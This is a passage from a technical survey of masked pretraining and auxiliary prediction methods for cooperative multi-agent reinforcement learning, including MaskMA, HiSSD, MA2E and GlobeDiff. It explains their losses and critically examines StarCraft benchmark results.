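| None | 0.598 ± 0.201 |
| First group only (mainly raw) | 0.819 ± 0.198 |
| Second group only (mainly latent) | 0.847 ± 0.112 |
| Both groups, without the masked-agent loss | 0.887 ± 0.122 |
| Both groups | 0.954 ± 0.046 |

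Either group alone produces most of the gain, and the difference between them is small compared with the spread of the results. Raw targets evidently hurt much less here than they did for MLR and RePreM, probably because almost all of these tasks, like MaskDP's, provide compact readings instead of images. Removing the masked-agent loss hurt more than removing either of the other two in its group, but that loss accounts for only 0.067 of the 0.356 total gain.

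MAPO-LSO is normally an auxiliary method, but Huh and Mohapatra also tried pretraining. They collected 10,000 trajectories with a random policy and trained on the auxiliary losses for 100 epochs before reinforcement learning. This raised the return by a further 21.0%. By contrast, pretraining on random play helped RePreM little on Atari.

### Shared team representations since 2025

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* that auxiliary prediction can substantially improve on training teams from rewards alone. Some newer methods use what an agent can't observe as the prediction target instead of masking at random.

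One example is IWoL, short for interaction-world latent, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*. During training, the agents exchange messages through an attention network. Each agent also computes a latent vector $z_i$ from its own observation, and two decoders try to recover other information from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_W \lVert D_W(z_i) - s_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_I \lVert D_I(z_i) - m_i \rVert^2 .$$

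The target $s_i$ is raw information available only in training, such as teammates' internal states or the physical properties of objects. The target $m_i$ is the latent message the agent would have after the exchange. In the main version, the agents stop exchanging messages after training and act only on their own observations. As in MA2CL, there is no pretraining phase.

Lee and colleagues tested IWoL on ten simulated driving and robot tasks, with four runs each. The baselines were MAPPO, MAT and two methods in which agents exchange messages. The table gives success rates on five of the tasks.

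| Task | Best baseline | IWoL without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cars at an intersection | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Five cars in a parking lot | 55.3% | 63.7% |
| Two walking robots at a narrow gate | 57.2% | 96.4% |
| Two walking robots herding sheep | 16.8% | 48.2% |
| Two robot hands throwing and catching | 5.0% | 20.0% |

The gains are largest on tasks where the baselines usually fail, though some baselines varied greatly between runs. When Lee and colleagues added the decoder for $s_i$ to the two message-passing baselines, the baselines improved on most tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from predicting hidden state rather than from IWoL's architecture. Lee and colleagues did not compare IWoL with MA2CL, which was a baseline for MA2E, a later masked method.

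In *One Future, Every Robot* (2026), every robot in a swarm must use its own information to predict the same latent summary of the swarm's future. Before anyone uses these predictions for control, the evaluation measures how accurate they are and how well they agree across robots.

*SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) also encourages agreement between agents. Its main contrastive loss pulls an agent's message toward the latent features of a teammate in a similar situation. MA2CL does nearly the reverse, since it counts every teammate's features as a wrong answer, even when two agents observe almost the same thing. SCALE-COMM's targets are latent, and its other losses include predicting an agent's future latent features and grouping messages around a limited set of prototypes.

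Unlike MA2CL, SCALE-COMM has a pretraining phase. The encoder first trains on experience from a hand-written policy, and PPO then trains the agents with a smaller auxiliary loss still applied. In a simulated warehouse with three robots, the resulting policy made 37.2 deliveries per episode, compared with 35.1 to 35.3 for encoders pretrained with three standard image-recognition objectives. The difference is about as large as each method's standard deviation, and SCALE-COMM took 77% longer to run on average. Abouelyazid and Hammad included no agent without pretraining in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the pretraining phase helped.

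## Masked pretraining on recorded team play: MaskMA

MaskMA trains a Transformer on recordings of expert teams while hiding some units from others. Unlike MA2CL, it keeps the whole network after training, as MaskDP and MTM do for single agents, and uses it to control teams in battles that aren't in the recordings.

### Two obstacles

In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a single network that could fight many different StarCraft battles without further training. The recorded battles used for training include the full state, so a Transformer can train on every unit's information at once, but during play each agent sees only the units near it. An unmasked version of the network won 91.3% of battles on its training maps with full information, but only 41.6% when each agent had local information.

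Teams also differ in size and in available actions, since every enemy in SMAC adds one attack action. The earlier Multi-Agent Decision Transformer (MADT) uses one list of actions long enough for every map and blocks the unavailable ones. The same entry can then mean different things on different maps, which makes it hard to transfer what the network has learned.

### Masking in the attention layers

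MaskMA masks the links between units instead of removing numbers from the input. Training works like this:

1. Take the last 10 global states from a recording. In each state, every unit, ally or enemy, gets one token with 42 numbers about that unit alone, such as its type, position and health. A battle of five marines against six gives 110 tokens.
2. Let each token attend to all tokens from the same time step or earlier ones.
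3. Draw a masking ratio $r$ between 0 and 1, and cut each of these links with probability $r$.
4. Pass the tokens through six Transformer blocks using only the remaining links, and predict the action of every allied unit.

With $t_i$ for the time step of token $i$, and $R_{ij}$ for a random number between 0 and 1, the mask is

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_i \text{ and } R_{ij} \ge r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

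and token $i$ can use token $j$ only where $m_{ij} = 1$. With $r = 0.5$, a marine's latest token keeps about 55 of its 110 links, so the network often has to choose an action without direct information about some teammates or enemies.

For decentralised execution, a different mask lets each agent attend only to units it can see. An agent may still receive information about units it can't see, because if A can see B and B can see C, information about C can reach B in one block and A in the next. Execution is strictly decentralised only if each agent runs the network separately on the tokens visible to it.

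### One output layer for teams of any size

MaskMA divides actions into those that involve only the unit itself, such as moving or stopping, and those directed at another unit, such as attacking an enemy or healing an ally. With $h_i$ for the Transformer's output for unit $i$, the scores are

$$\ell_i^{\text{self}} = W h_i , \qquad \ell_{i \to j} = w^\top [h_i ; h_j] ,$$

where $[h_i ; h_j]$ joins the two vectors, and $W$ and $w$ are learned weights (leaving out constant terms). The first formula gives one score for each self-directed action, and the second gives one score for acting on unit $j$. A softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. If there are six self-directed actions, an agent facing six enemies has 12 scores and an agent facing nine has 15, all from the same weights. The score for attacking an enemy depends on that enemy's features and not on its place in a list.

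The training target is the action that the expert took. For $M$ allied units and $L$ time steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{LM} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi(a_i^t \mid \text{masked states}) .$$

The loss for one action is 0.22 if the network assigned the expert's choice a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it assigned 0.2. MaskMA's method is masked imitation because, unlike MaskDP, it never reconstructs the hidden information. MaskMA has no reward-driven phase after pretraining, whereas MA-FPPO continues with online learning.

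### Results on 60 unseen maps

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained MaskMA on recorded battles from 11 maps, with 10,000 battles from each of nine maps and 50,000 from each of the other two. Experts trained with ACE, a strong reinforcement-learning method, played these battles and averaged a return of 19.2, close to the maximum of 20 under SMAC's usual scaling. The researchers then tested the network on 60 other maps, with 32 battles per map and four training runs.

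| Win rate | MaskMA, full information | MaskMA, local information | MADT, local information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 training maps | 90.9% | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| 60 unseen maps | 79.7% | 77.8% | 43.7% |
| Unseen, up to 10 units (23 maps) | 76.3% | 74.4% | 43.6% |
| Unseen, 10 to 20 units (22 maps) | 83.8% | 80.1% | 46.8% |
| Unseen, over 20 units (15 maps) | 79.0% | 79.5% | 39.5% |

MADT trains each agent separately on its own observations, so the switch to local information doesn't hurt its performance. Its main weakness is probably its action list. It did about as well as MaskMA on the training maps 5m_vs_6m and 8m_vs_9m, but on the unseen map 10m_vs_11m it won no battles, while MaskMA won 78.9%.

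The ablations support both parts of the design:

| Win rate on the training maps | Full information | Local information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| Random masking only | 39.5% | 39.9% |
| Split actions only | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Both, masking ratio 0.2 | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| Both, masking ratio 0.5 | 88.2% | 71.5% |
| Both, masking ratio 0.8 | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Both, mask matches what each agent can see | 56.0% | 83.6% |
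| Both, random ratio from 0 to 1 | 90.9% | 89.4% |

As in MaskDP, a range of masking ratios worked better than any fixed ratio. With local information, the range also did better than a mask that reproduced each agent's actual field of view, perhaps because random masks expose the network to more varied combinations of units. All these figures come from the training maps, so they show that masking prepares the network to act on local information, but not how much it helps on new maps.

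Liu, Zhang and colleagues also changed teams during a battle. When one of eight marines stopped moving a fifth of the way through a fight against nine, the win rate fell from 86.7% to 1.6%. A team of seven never won against nine, but adding an eighth marine at the same point raised the win rate to 80.5%. The network evidently copes with a changing team, but the results depend heavily on whether the team has enough marines to win.

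### Learning skills instead: ODIS and HiSSD

Other methods extract reusable patterns of behaviour, called skills, from recordings of several tasks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced ODIS in *Discovering Generalizable Multi-Agent Coordination Skills from Multi-Task Offline Data*. It has two stages. In the first, an encoder $q$ receives the full state $s$ and the recorded actions $a$, and assigns each agent $i$ one of a limited set of skills, $z_i$. A decoder $p$ must then recover the agent's action from this skill and the agent's own history $h_i$. As *Latent Skill Discovery* (2024), a set of notes on the method, describes it, training maximises

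$$\mathbb{E} \sum_i \Big[ \log p(a_i \mid h_i, z_i) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_i \mid s, a) \,\Vert\, \text{uniform}\big) \Big] .$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, discourages the encoder from overusing a few skills. In the second stage, the agents use offline Q-learning, with a mixing network like QMIX's, to learn which skills to choose. ODIS has a true pretraining stage followed by reinforcement learning, though both use only recorded data.

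HiSSD, the successor that Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, trains everything together. Each agent computes two vectors from its own observations. The first, a common skill $c_i$, should capture cooperation that is useful across tasks. A predictor $f$ receives the common skills of all $K$ agents and must predict the next global state, with the loss

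$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = -\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t + \gamma \bar{V}_{t+1} - V_t}{\alpha}\right) \log f(s_{t+1} \mid c_1, \dots, c_K) .$$

Here $V_t$ is the estimated value of the current situation, $\bar{V}_{t+1}$ is the estimated value of the predicted next one, and $\alpha = 10$ in the StarCraft experiments. A step 5 points better than expected counts about 1.65 times as much as one that matches expectations.

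The second vector is a task-specific skill. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of two agents in the same task and pushes them away from the vectors of agents in other tasks. The action decoder learns by imitation to predict the recorded action from the agent's observation and both skills. HiSSD combines a generative objective with contrastive learning and imitation. Unlike MaskMA, it needs reward labels.

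Both methods use three sets of StarCraft tasks, each with three training maps:

- Marine-Easy trains on equal battles of 3, 5 and 10 marines a side, and tests on seven other sizes up to 12.
- Marine-Hard trains on 3m, 5m_vs_6m and 9m_vs_10m, and tests on nine maps, up to 13m_vs_15m.
- Stalker-Zealot trains on 2s3z, 2s4z and 3s5z, and tests on ten other combinations of the same two unit types.

The recordings come in four qualities. "Expert" data comes from QMIX after two million training steps, and "medium" data from a QMIX policy that wins half as often as the expert. "Medium-expert" mixes the two, and "medium-replay" is the experience stored while the medium policy was learning. The table gives average win rates on the unseen maps of the two harder sets. For each map, the imitation baseline is whichever of two Transformers did better.

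| Unseen maps | Imitation | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine-Hard, expert | 46.8% | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Marine-Hard, medium | 25.6% | 34.5% | 47.2% |
| Marine-Hard, medium-expert | 38.8% | 43.7% | 55.8% |
| Marine-Hard, medium-replay | 41.2% | 42.5% | 48.1% |
| Stalker-Zealot, expert | 60.9% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium | 19.8% | 24.7% | 16.6% |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium-expert | 37.5% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
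| Stalker-Zealot, medium-replay | 13.6% | 11.0% | 13.6% |

HiSSD clearly leads with marines. With mixed teams its advantage is smaller, and with medium data it does worse than imitation. Liu, Shu and colleagues suspect that general patterns of cooperation are harder to learn from limited data when units differ.

These figures come from the best policy found during each training run, which overstates the performance of unstable methods. Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026), in *STAIRS-Former*, reran HiSSD and ODIS and reported results for the final policies. Across all three task sets and four data qualities, HiSSD won 54.7% of battles on unseen maps and ODIS won 32.3%. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) also reports that ODIS fails to discover effective skills from small source tasks.

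HiSSD's ablation gives some evidence that a generative objective helps with transfer. Removing next-state prediction lowered the Marine-Hard win rate on unseen maps by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the data. On the training maps, the change ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 4.

STAIRS-Former also randomly hides other units from an agent's observation during training, but this had a smaller effect than in MaskMA. Without it, the win rate on unseen maps fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Much of the benefit of masking in MaskMA probably comes from closing the gap between full and local information. STAIRS-Former has no such gap because it already trains on local observations.

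### How new the unseen maps are

All nine unit types in MaskMA's test maps also appear in its training maps, and the opponent is always the game's built-in AI. The test maps differ from the training maps in the number of units and in which types fight together or against each other. *Masked Pretraining for Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the results for each map. With local information, MaskMA won more than 95% of battles on 27 of the 60 maps and fewer than half on 11. Some of the easy maps are one-sided, such as five marines against four, where MADT also won every battle.

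MaskMA won 99.2% of battles on the training map 3s5z but only 8.6% on 2s3z, a smaller battle with the same unit types. 2s3z isn't especially hard, since the QMIX expert in HiSSD's data won 96% of its battles there.

On 2s5z, a map none of the methods trained on, MaskMA won 7.0% of games, while HiSSD won 79.7% with expert data and the imitation baseline won 75.6%. HiSSD and the baseline had trained on three different mixtures of stalkers and zealots. In MaskMA's training maps, every allied team with both types had exactly three stalkers and five zealots. The training maps probably matter more here than the method, since plain imitation did nearly as well as HiSSD, although the recordings and other details also differ.

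Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three models on recordings from four other team environments. Training on several tasks instead of one raised performance on unseen tasks 3.2-fold on average. In a simulated warehouse, adding more recordings of the same tasks improved results on those tasks but barely helped on new ones. Their models choose the team's actions centrally, so the results may not fully apply to decentralised agents. MaskMA's ablations also varied the number of training maps, although Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues list it among earlier studies that kept the number of training tasks fixed. Its win rate on unseen maps rose most sharply between five and eight training maps.

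Hidaoui and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a policy's return on a new task $z$ can fall below the best possible:

$$\text{shortfall}(z) \le \varepsilon + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z) .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the shortfall on the training tasks $z_i$, $d$ measures how much two tasks differ in their rewards and dynamics, and $L$ limits how quickly a policy's return can change with that distance. A new training task helps if it is closer to the test task than the existing ones. However, the bound is loose when $L$ is large, and in StarCraft a single extra unit can decide the battle. HiSSD, trained on expert data, won 86.3% of battles on 10m_vs_11m but only 14.5% on 10m_vs_12m.

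On the less predictable battles of SMACv2, Jeon and colleagues measured average win rates of 31.0% on training tasks and 30.0% on unseen ones for STAIRS-Former, and 25.1% and 24.1% for HiSSD. Both methods win almost as often on unseen tasks as on training tasks, but they win less than a third of their battles on either.

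## Reconstructing what teammates see: MA2E

MaskMA learns to act when information is missing, but it doesn't reconstruct that information. *MA2E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pretrains a masked autoencoder to reconstruct the observations and actions of whole teammates. Each agent then runs the autoencoder while it acts, with its own recent history as the only input and everything about its teammates masked.

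The motivating example for MA2E is a battle in which one unit sees a single enemy while its two teammates see four and five. The first unit has reason to attack, and the others have reason to retreat. If each could infer what the others see, they might settle on the same plan without exchanging messages.

Inferring other agents from local information predates MA2E. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an encoder to turn one agent's history into a latent vector, and a decoder to reconstruct another agent's observations and actions from that vector. Only the encoder runs during execution, whereas MA2E also runs its decoder so that the policy receives the reconstructed data.

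### How MA2E works

Pretraining comes before any reward-driven learning:

1. Let the agents act at random, and store what happens in a buffer.
2. Take the last $T$ time steps of all $n$ agents. Each agent's record at time $t$ is $\tau_t^i = (o_t^i, a_t^i)$, its observation and its action.
3. Pick $k$ agents at random and mask all of their records.
4. Add codes that identify the time step and the agent.
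5. Pass the result through a Transformer encoder and decoder, which output a record $\tilde{\tau}_t^i$ for every agent at every step.
6. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, and repeat until the loss falls to 0.015 or a set number of training steps has passed.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MA2E}} = \frac{1}{nT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \tau_t^i - \tilde{\tau}_t^i \rVert^2 .$$

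It covers visible agents as well as masked ones, whereas the masked autoencoder for images counts errors only on hidden patches.

Kang and colleagues then empty the buffer and start reinforcement learning. The autoencoder continues to train at intervals on the team's new experience with the same loss, while the policy has a separate loss. In MA2CL, by contrast, a masked loss and the reward-driven loss train one encoder together from the start.

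When agent $i$ has to act, it feeds its own last $T$ steps into the autoencoder and masks everyone else. The autoencoder outputs a current record for each agent, and the agent's real observation replaces the reconstructed version of it. An attention layer then combines the teammates' records into one vector $c_i$:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij} W_v \tilde{\tau}^j , \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_k \tilde{\tau}^i)^\top W_q \tilde{\tau}^j\big)}{\sum_{l \ne i} \exp\big((W_k \tilde{\tau}^i)^\top W_q \tilde{\tau}^l\big)} ,$$

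where $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. Meanwhile, the base algorithm's usual network processes the agent's own history. A small final network receives $c_i$ together with the features from that network's last hidden layer, and outputs the agent's action values or action probabilities. With QMIX as the base algorithm, the action values then enter the mixing network as usual during training.

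### An example with three agents

Suppose units A, B and C stand on a line at positions 0, 3 and 8, with an enemy at 5. Each unit observes the relative position of anything within 6 squares, and 0 for anything farther away.

| Observer | A | B | C | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +3 | 0 | +5 |
| B | −3 | – | +5 | +2 |
| C | 0 | −5 | – | −3 |

If pretraining masks B's observation, the other two are enough to recover everything B sees. A's observation puts A at −3 and the enemy at +2 relative to B, and C's observation puts C at +5.

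In a real battle, A has only its own row. From that row it can work out that B sees A at −3 and the enemy at +2, but C could be anywhere out of A's sight. The autoencoder has to predict C's position from earlier sightings and from where C usually stood in the training data. If it predicts position 7 instead of 8, it reconstructs B's row as −3, +4, +2 and C's row as 0, −4, −2. Three of these numbers are off by 1. If we leave out the actions and use a single time step, the loss is $3/3 = 1$.

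If the attention layer gives B a score of 2 and C a score of 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A's policy then gets most of its information about its teammates from B's more reliable reconstruction, though the layer has to learn this weighting from reward.

The example also shows that acting is harder than pretraining with one masked agent. An agent in a team of six must infer its five teammates' histories from its own, which matches the training task only when $k = 5$. Kang and colleagues don't include $k$ in their list of settings.

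C independently reconstructs A, and nothing in the method makes the two agents' estimates agree. According to *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026), such divergence often harms coordination, and no existing approach reliably gives decentralised agents complete and consistent estimates of the global state.

### Results on StarCraft

Kang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, training for 2 million steps each time. Their base algorithm was a carefully tuned QMIX from Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. On the harder SMAC maps, QMIX with MA2E learned faster and won more often than all the baselines, including plain QMIX and MA2CL. The lead was largest on corridor and 6h_vs_8z, where the baselines had hardly begun to win by the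 end of training. The comparison with MA2CL is loose because Song and colleagues designed MA2CL for MAPPO and MAT, and some of their own SMAC runs lasted much longer than 2 million steps.

A second comparison used MAIC, CommFormer and QMIX-att, three methods whose agents exchange information while they act. The table shows the best of the three on each map. The last column comes from Hu and colleagues, who tuned QMIX separately for each map and trained it on 10 million samples.

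| Win rate | MA2E, 2M steps | Best communicating method, 2M steps | QMIX alone, 10M samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 99% | 86% (MAIC) | 100% |
| 2c_vs_64zg (1M steps) | 97% | 76% (MAIC) | 100% |
| corridor | 91% | 30% (QMIX-att) | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 53% | 14% (QMIX-att) | 93% |
| MMM2 | 79% | 97% (MAIC) | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 48% | 81% (QMIX-att) | 90% |

MA2E leads on four maps and trails on two. On 5m_vs_6m, it lost to all three communicating methods. On corridor and 6h_vs_8z, MAIC and CommFormer won no battles, which is a sign of slow learning or poor tuning. This is weak evidence about the value of messages, since QMIX eventually solves corridor without them.

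The last column matters most for interpreting MA2E because it shows that plain QMIX clearly reaches 90% or more on all six maps if it trains for long enough, even though Hu and colleagues report their best median win rates, which somewhat overstate its typical performance. MA2E's 91% on corridor after 2 million steps is therefore a large gain in sample efficiency, not evidence that reconstruction lets a team win battles it otherwise couldn't. Kang and colleagues didn't train MA2E for 10 million steps, so its final win rate on the harder maps is unknown, although QMIX leaves almost no room for improvement on most of these maps.

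The QMIX baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been on 6h_vs_8z. QMIX agents start by acting at random and gradually stop over a set number of steps. Hu and colleagues found that lengthening this period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38%. Kang and colleagues list 100,000 steps for all their value-based methods. However, 500,000 steps is a quarter of a 2-million-step run, so the longer period might not have helped by the end of the run.

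### Fewer steps, but about the same time

MA2E runs a Transformer at every decision, which makes each step slower. Kang and colleagues measured the resources used to train until convergence on two maps. The row that includes pretraining shows the sum of two of their figures.

| | 3s_vs_5z, MA2E | 3s_vs_5z, QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg, MA2E | 2c_vs_64zg, QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to convergence | 2.03M | 3.52M | 0.64M | 1.02M |
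| Steps per second | 33 | 54 | 22 | 32 |
| Time to convergence | 17.05 h | 18.22 h | 7.97 h | 8.76 h |
| Pretraining | 0.77 h | – | 0.84 h | – |
| Time including pretraining | 17.82 h | 18.22 h | 8.81 h | 8.76 h |
| Parameters | 0.43M | 0.12M | 0.98M | 0.65M |

On 3s_vs_5z, MA2E needs 42% fewer steps but saves only about 2% of the time once pretraining is included. On 2c_vs_64zg, it needs 37% fewer steps but takes slightly longer overall. The step counts exclude the random play used for pretraining. Needing fewer steps helps when each step takes a lot of time or money, as with physical robots, but in a simulator this fast it barely changes the total time.

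QMIX needed 3.52 million steps to converge on 3s_vs_5z, but the main comparison on that map stops at 2 million, a little over halfway to that point. The convergence figures don't include each method's final win rate.

### Which parts of the design matter

The ablations used 3s_vs_5z, and Kang and colleagues drew similar conclusions from 2c_vs_64zg. Masking whole agents worked better than masking random parts of the input at MaskDP's range of ratios. Kang and colleagues argue that whole-agent masks teach the network how agents relate to one another. Whole-agent masks also resemble execution much more closely, because with random masks the network can often fill a gap from the same teammate's record one step earlier, which the agent does not have when it acts. Similarly, hiding the entire future beat random masking in Zeng and colleagues' maze experiments.

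The autoencoder also needs codes for both the agent and the time step. With only one, MA2E did about as well as plain QMIX, and with time codes alone it was sometimes worse. Network size alone therefore can't explain MA2E's improvement, since the single-code versions are as large as the full version, or nearly so. Size needed to be ruled out because MA2E has more than three times as many parameters as QMIX on this map, and Hu and colleagues found that just widening QMIX's layers raised its win rate by 18% on another hard map.

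Kang and colleagues also tried histories of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps. Five was best, with no consistent trend among the others.

Using both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the best results. Without fine-tuning, the autoencoder has trained only on random play and must reconstruct the very different situations a skilled team gets into. Without pretraining, the policy receives meaningless reconstructions early on. Agents without pretraining tended to do better than those without fine-tuning, but their results varied a great deal from run to run. Pretraining on random play therefore seems mostly to make results more consistent, while much of the benefit comes from continuing to train the autoencoder alongside the policy.

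A transfer experiment also supports this. Kang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with QMIX, then moved it to VDN, an algorithm that adds up the agents' values, and fine-tuned it there without new pretraining. The transferred autoencoder did better than a newly pretrained one on a hard map and about as well on a super-hard one, presumably because it had already trained on competent play. The experiment only tested transfer between algorithms, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder works on a new task.

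MA2E also improved QPLEX, RIIT and IPPO, and it improved VDN on three drills in Google Research Football. The football results are harder to interpret because Ellis and colleagues describe that simulator as fully observable. If it was also fully observable in these experiments, the gain would have to come from predicting teammates' actions or from having the same information in a more convenient form.

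### Rough reconstructions that work like full observation

To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues had one agent in 3s_vs_5z infer what a teammate observed. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in the inferred observation | Untrained | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Health | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| All features | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Pretraining accounts for most of the improvement in position and less than two thirds of the improvement in health. However, an untrained network is a weak baseline, which a predictor that always outputs the average observation would also beat. Without comparing the autoencoder to such a predictor, it is hard to tell how much it infers about a particular battle. Even after fine-tuning, the overall error is 63% of what it was before any training.

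The reconstructions are still good enough for the policy. In another test, Kang and colleagues gave the attention layer the true information instead of the reconstruction. On four SMAC maps, this version's learning curves were similar to MA2E's, and both methods outperformed QMIX with only local observations, most clearly on 3s_vs_5z.

They concluded that MA2E infers information close to the full state. Given the errors in the table, it seems more likely that the policy needs only a rough idea of what its teammates see. It may also be that little of importance is hidden in these battles. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the agents' sight range from 9 to 3 in SMACv2, and MAPPO's win rate dropped by only 0.03.

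### When views don't overlap

MA2E fails on 1o_2r_vs_4r, a map from *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019), a paper on learning when to send messages. The team has one scout and two fighters. The scout starts next to the enemies in a random corner, out of the fighters' sight, and the fighters have to find the enemies. MA2E won less often than QMIX-att, whose scout can report the enemies' location, but did no worse than plain QMIX.

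The autoencoder fails because the fighters' observations don't show where the enemies are. Suppose the fighters are at corner $(0,0)$ and the enemies are equally likely to be at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$. The fighters observe the same thing in all three cases, so the autoencoder must give the same output. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the three corners, $(2/3, 2/3)$, where the enemies never are.

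Yang and colleagues built GlobeDiff to address this problem. A local observation $x$ can fit many global states $s$, and a network that predicts a single state blends them. GlobeDiff instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by $x$, to produce one plausible state. In the example, it would output one of the three corners. Like MA2E, the model first trains on previously collected data and continues to train during reinforcement learning.

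A plausible state isn't necessarily the true one. If the model were perfect, its sample $\hat{s}$ and the true state $s$ would be independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected error would be

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2 = 2\,\text{Var}(s \mid x) .$$

For the three corners the variance is $4/9$, so sampling has an expected squared error of $8/9$, twice that of guessing the average. The fighters would at least walk to a real corner, but to the right one only a third of the time.

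Yang and colleagues tested GlobeDiff on versions of SMAC and SMACv2 that remove enemies' types and health from the observations. MAPPO with GlobeDiff outperformed three other ways of handling hidden information on most maps. When they replaced the diffusion model with a simple feed-forward network or a variational autoencoder, the agents did no better than plain MAPPO on most maps. The feed-forward result supports their argument against guessing a single state. But a variational autoencoder can also generate several different states from one observation, so blending can't be the whole explanation, and Yang and colleagues point to its limited capacity. They didn't test MA2E. In the SMACv2 battles, their agents also shared observations while acting, which makes the hidden state much easier to infer.

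An agent could also benefit from knowing how uncertain its estimate is. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) pretrains a model that infers the hidden state from one agent's history and quantifies the uncertainty of its prediction. This method needs the full state only during pretraining, whereas MA2E needs every agent's records throughout training because it keeps fine-tuning.

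Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful if one agent observes something that another agent needs, doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. Such partial observability makes 1o_2r_vs_4r hard. By definition, MA2E can't recover the missing information. It can only extract what an agent's own history already implies, which helps when QMIX's ordinary network is slow to learn the same thing from rewards.

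Too much overlap between teammates' views also reduces the benefit. When the enemy surrounds the team in SMACv2, the allies start close together and see nearly the same things. They are more spread out, and their views overlap less, when the two sides face each other across the map. MA2E beat QMIX in both cases, but by much more in the second. It appears to work best when a teammate's view overlaps enough to provide clues but still contains something new.

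### Smaller gains on SMACv2

MA2E's overall advantage was smaller on SMACv2 than on SMAC, and Kang and colleagues discuss whether this means MA2E overfits. SMAC battles always start the same way, so an autoencoder could do well by memorising where each teammate usually is at each moment. SMACv2's random starts and unit types would make that memorisation much less useful.

Kang and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that SMACv2 is difficult for every algorithm, partly because some of its randomly generated battles can't be won. Unwinnable battles would limit all win rates and so narrow the gaps between methods, but they didn't measure how common such battles are.

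The second reply is an experiment on a version of 3s_vs_5z in which both sides start at random places within an area of the map. After training on this version, MA2E again did far better than QMIX. This is good evidence that MA2E doesn't depend on memorising one fixed opening. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the agents were trained and tested under the same random conditions, always with three stalkers against five zealots.

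Kang and colleagues acknowledge that MA2E's structure makes it relatively difficult to adapt to a varying number of agents. Testing it on other team sizes would require changes to the method, so it could not easily be tested on a set like MaskMA's 60 unseen maps.

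## Inferring unseen entities: MA2RL

MA2E creates its training task by masking whole teammates. MA2RL, which Feng and colleagues proposed the same year, instead treats the units an agent can't see as masked. The network learns to infer them from the units in view and from the agent's past. Because MA2RL handles each unit separately, it can run on teams of different sizes without changes to the network.

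### A mask set by the environment

Let $s_i^t = [s_{i1}^t, \dots, s_{im}^t]$ be the features of all $m$ entities at time $t$, written from agent $i$'s point of view. The agent's observation is then

$$o_i^t = M_i^t \cdot s_i^t , \qquad M_{ij}^t \in \{0, 1\} ,$$

where $M_{ij}^t = 0$ if agent $i$ can't see entity $j$, whose features then appear as zeros. The StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z has eight entities. A stalker that sees itself, one ally and two zealots has the mask $(1,1,0,1,1,0,0,0)$, a masking ratio of 50%. If two more zealots come into range, the ratio drops to 25%.

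Researchers don't have to choose a masking ratio, and the masks in training are the same kind the agent faces when it acts. But they can't control how hard the prediction task is, because the ratio depends on how the team moves, and when everything is in view there is nothing to infer. Natural masks also aren't necessarily the best ones for training. In MaskMA's ablation, random masks did somewhat better than masks matching each agent's field of view, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the two.

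Inference also works differently than it does with images. The order of entities in an observation carries no information, so MA2RL needs no position codes. History matters much more, because if an agent sees an enemy from step 5 to step 10 and then loses sight of it, those six steps are good evidence of where it is at step 11. The behaviour of visible teammates can also help.

### Networks that fit any team size

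MA2RL builds on earlier networks that also divide an observation into entities, and Feng and colleagues use three of them as baselines.

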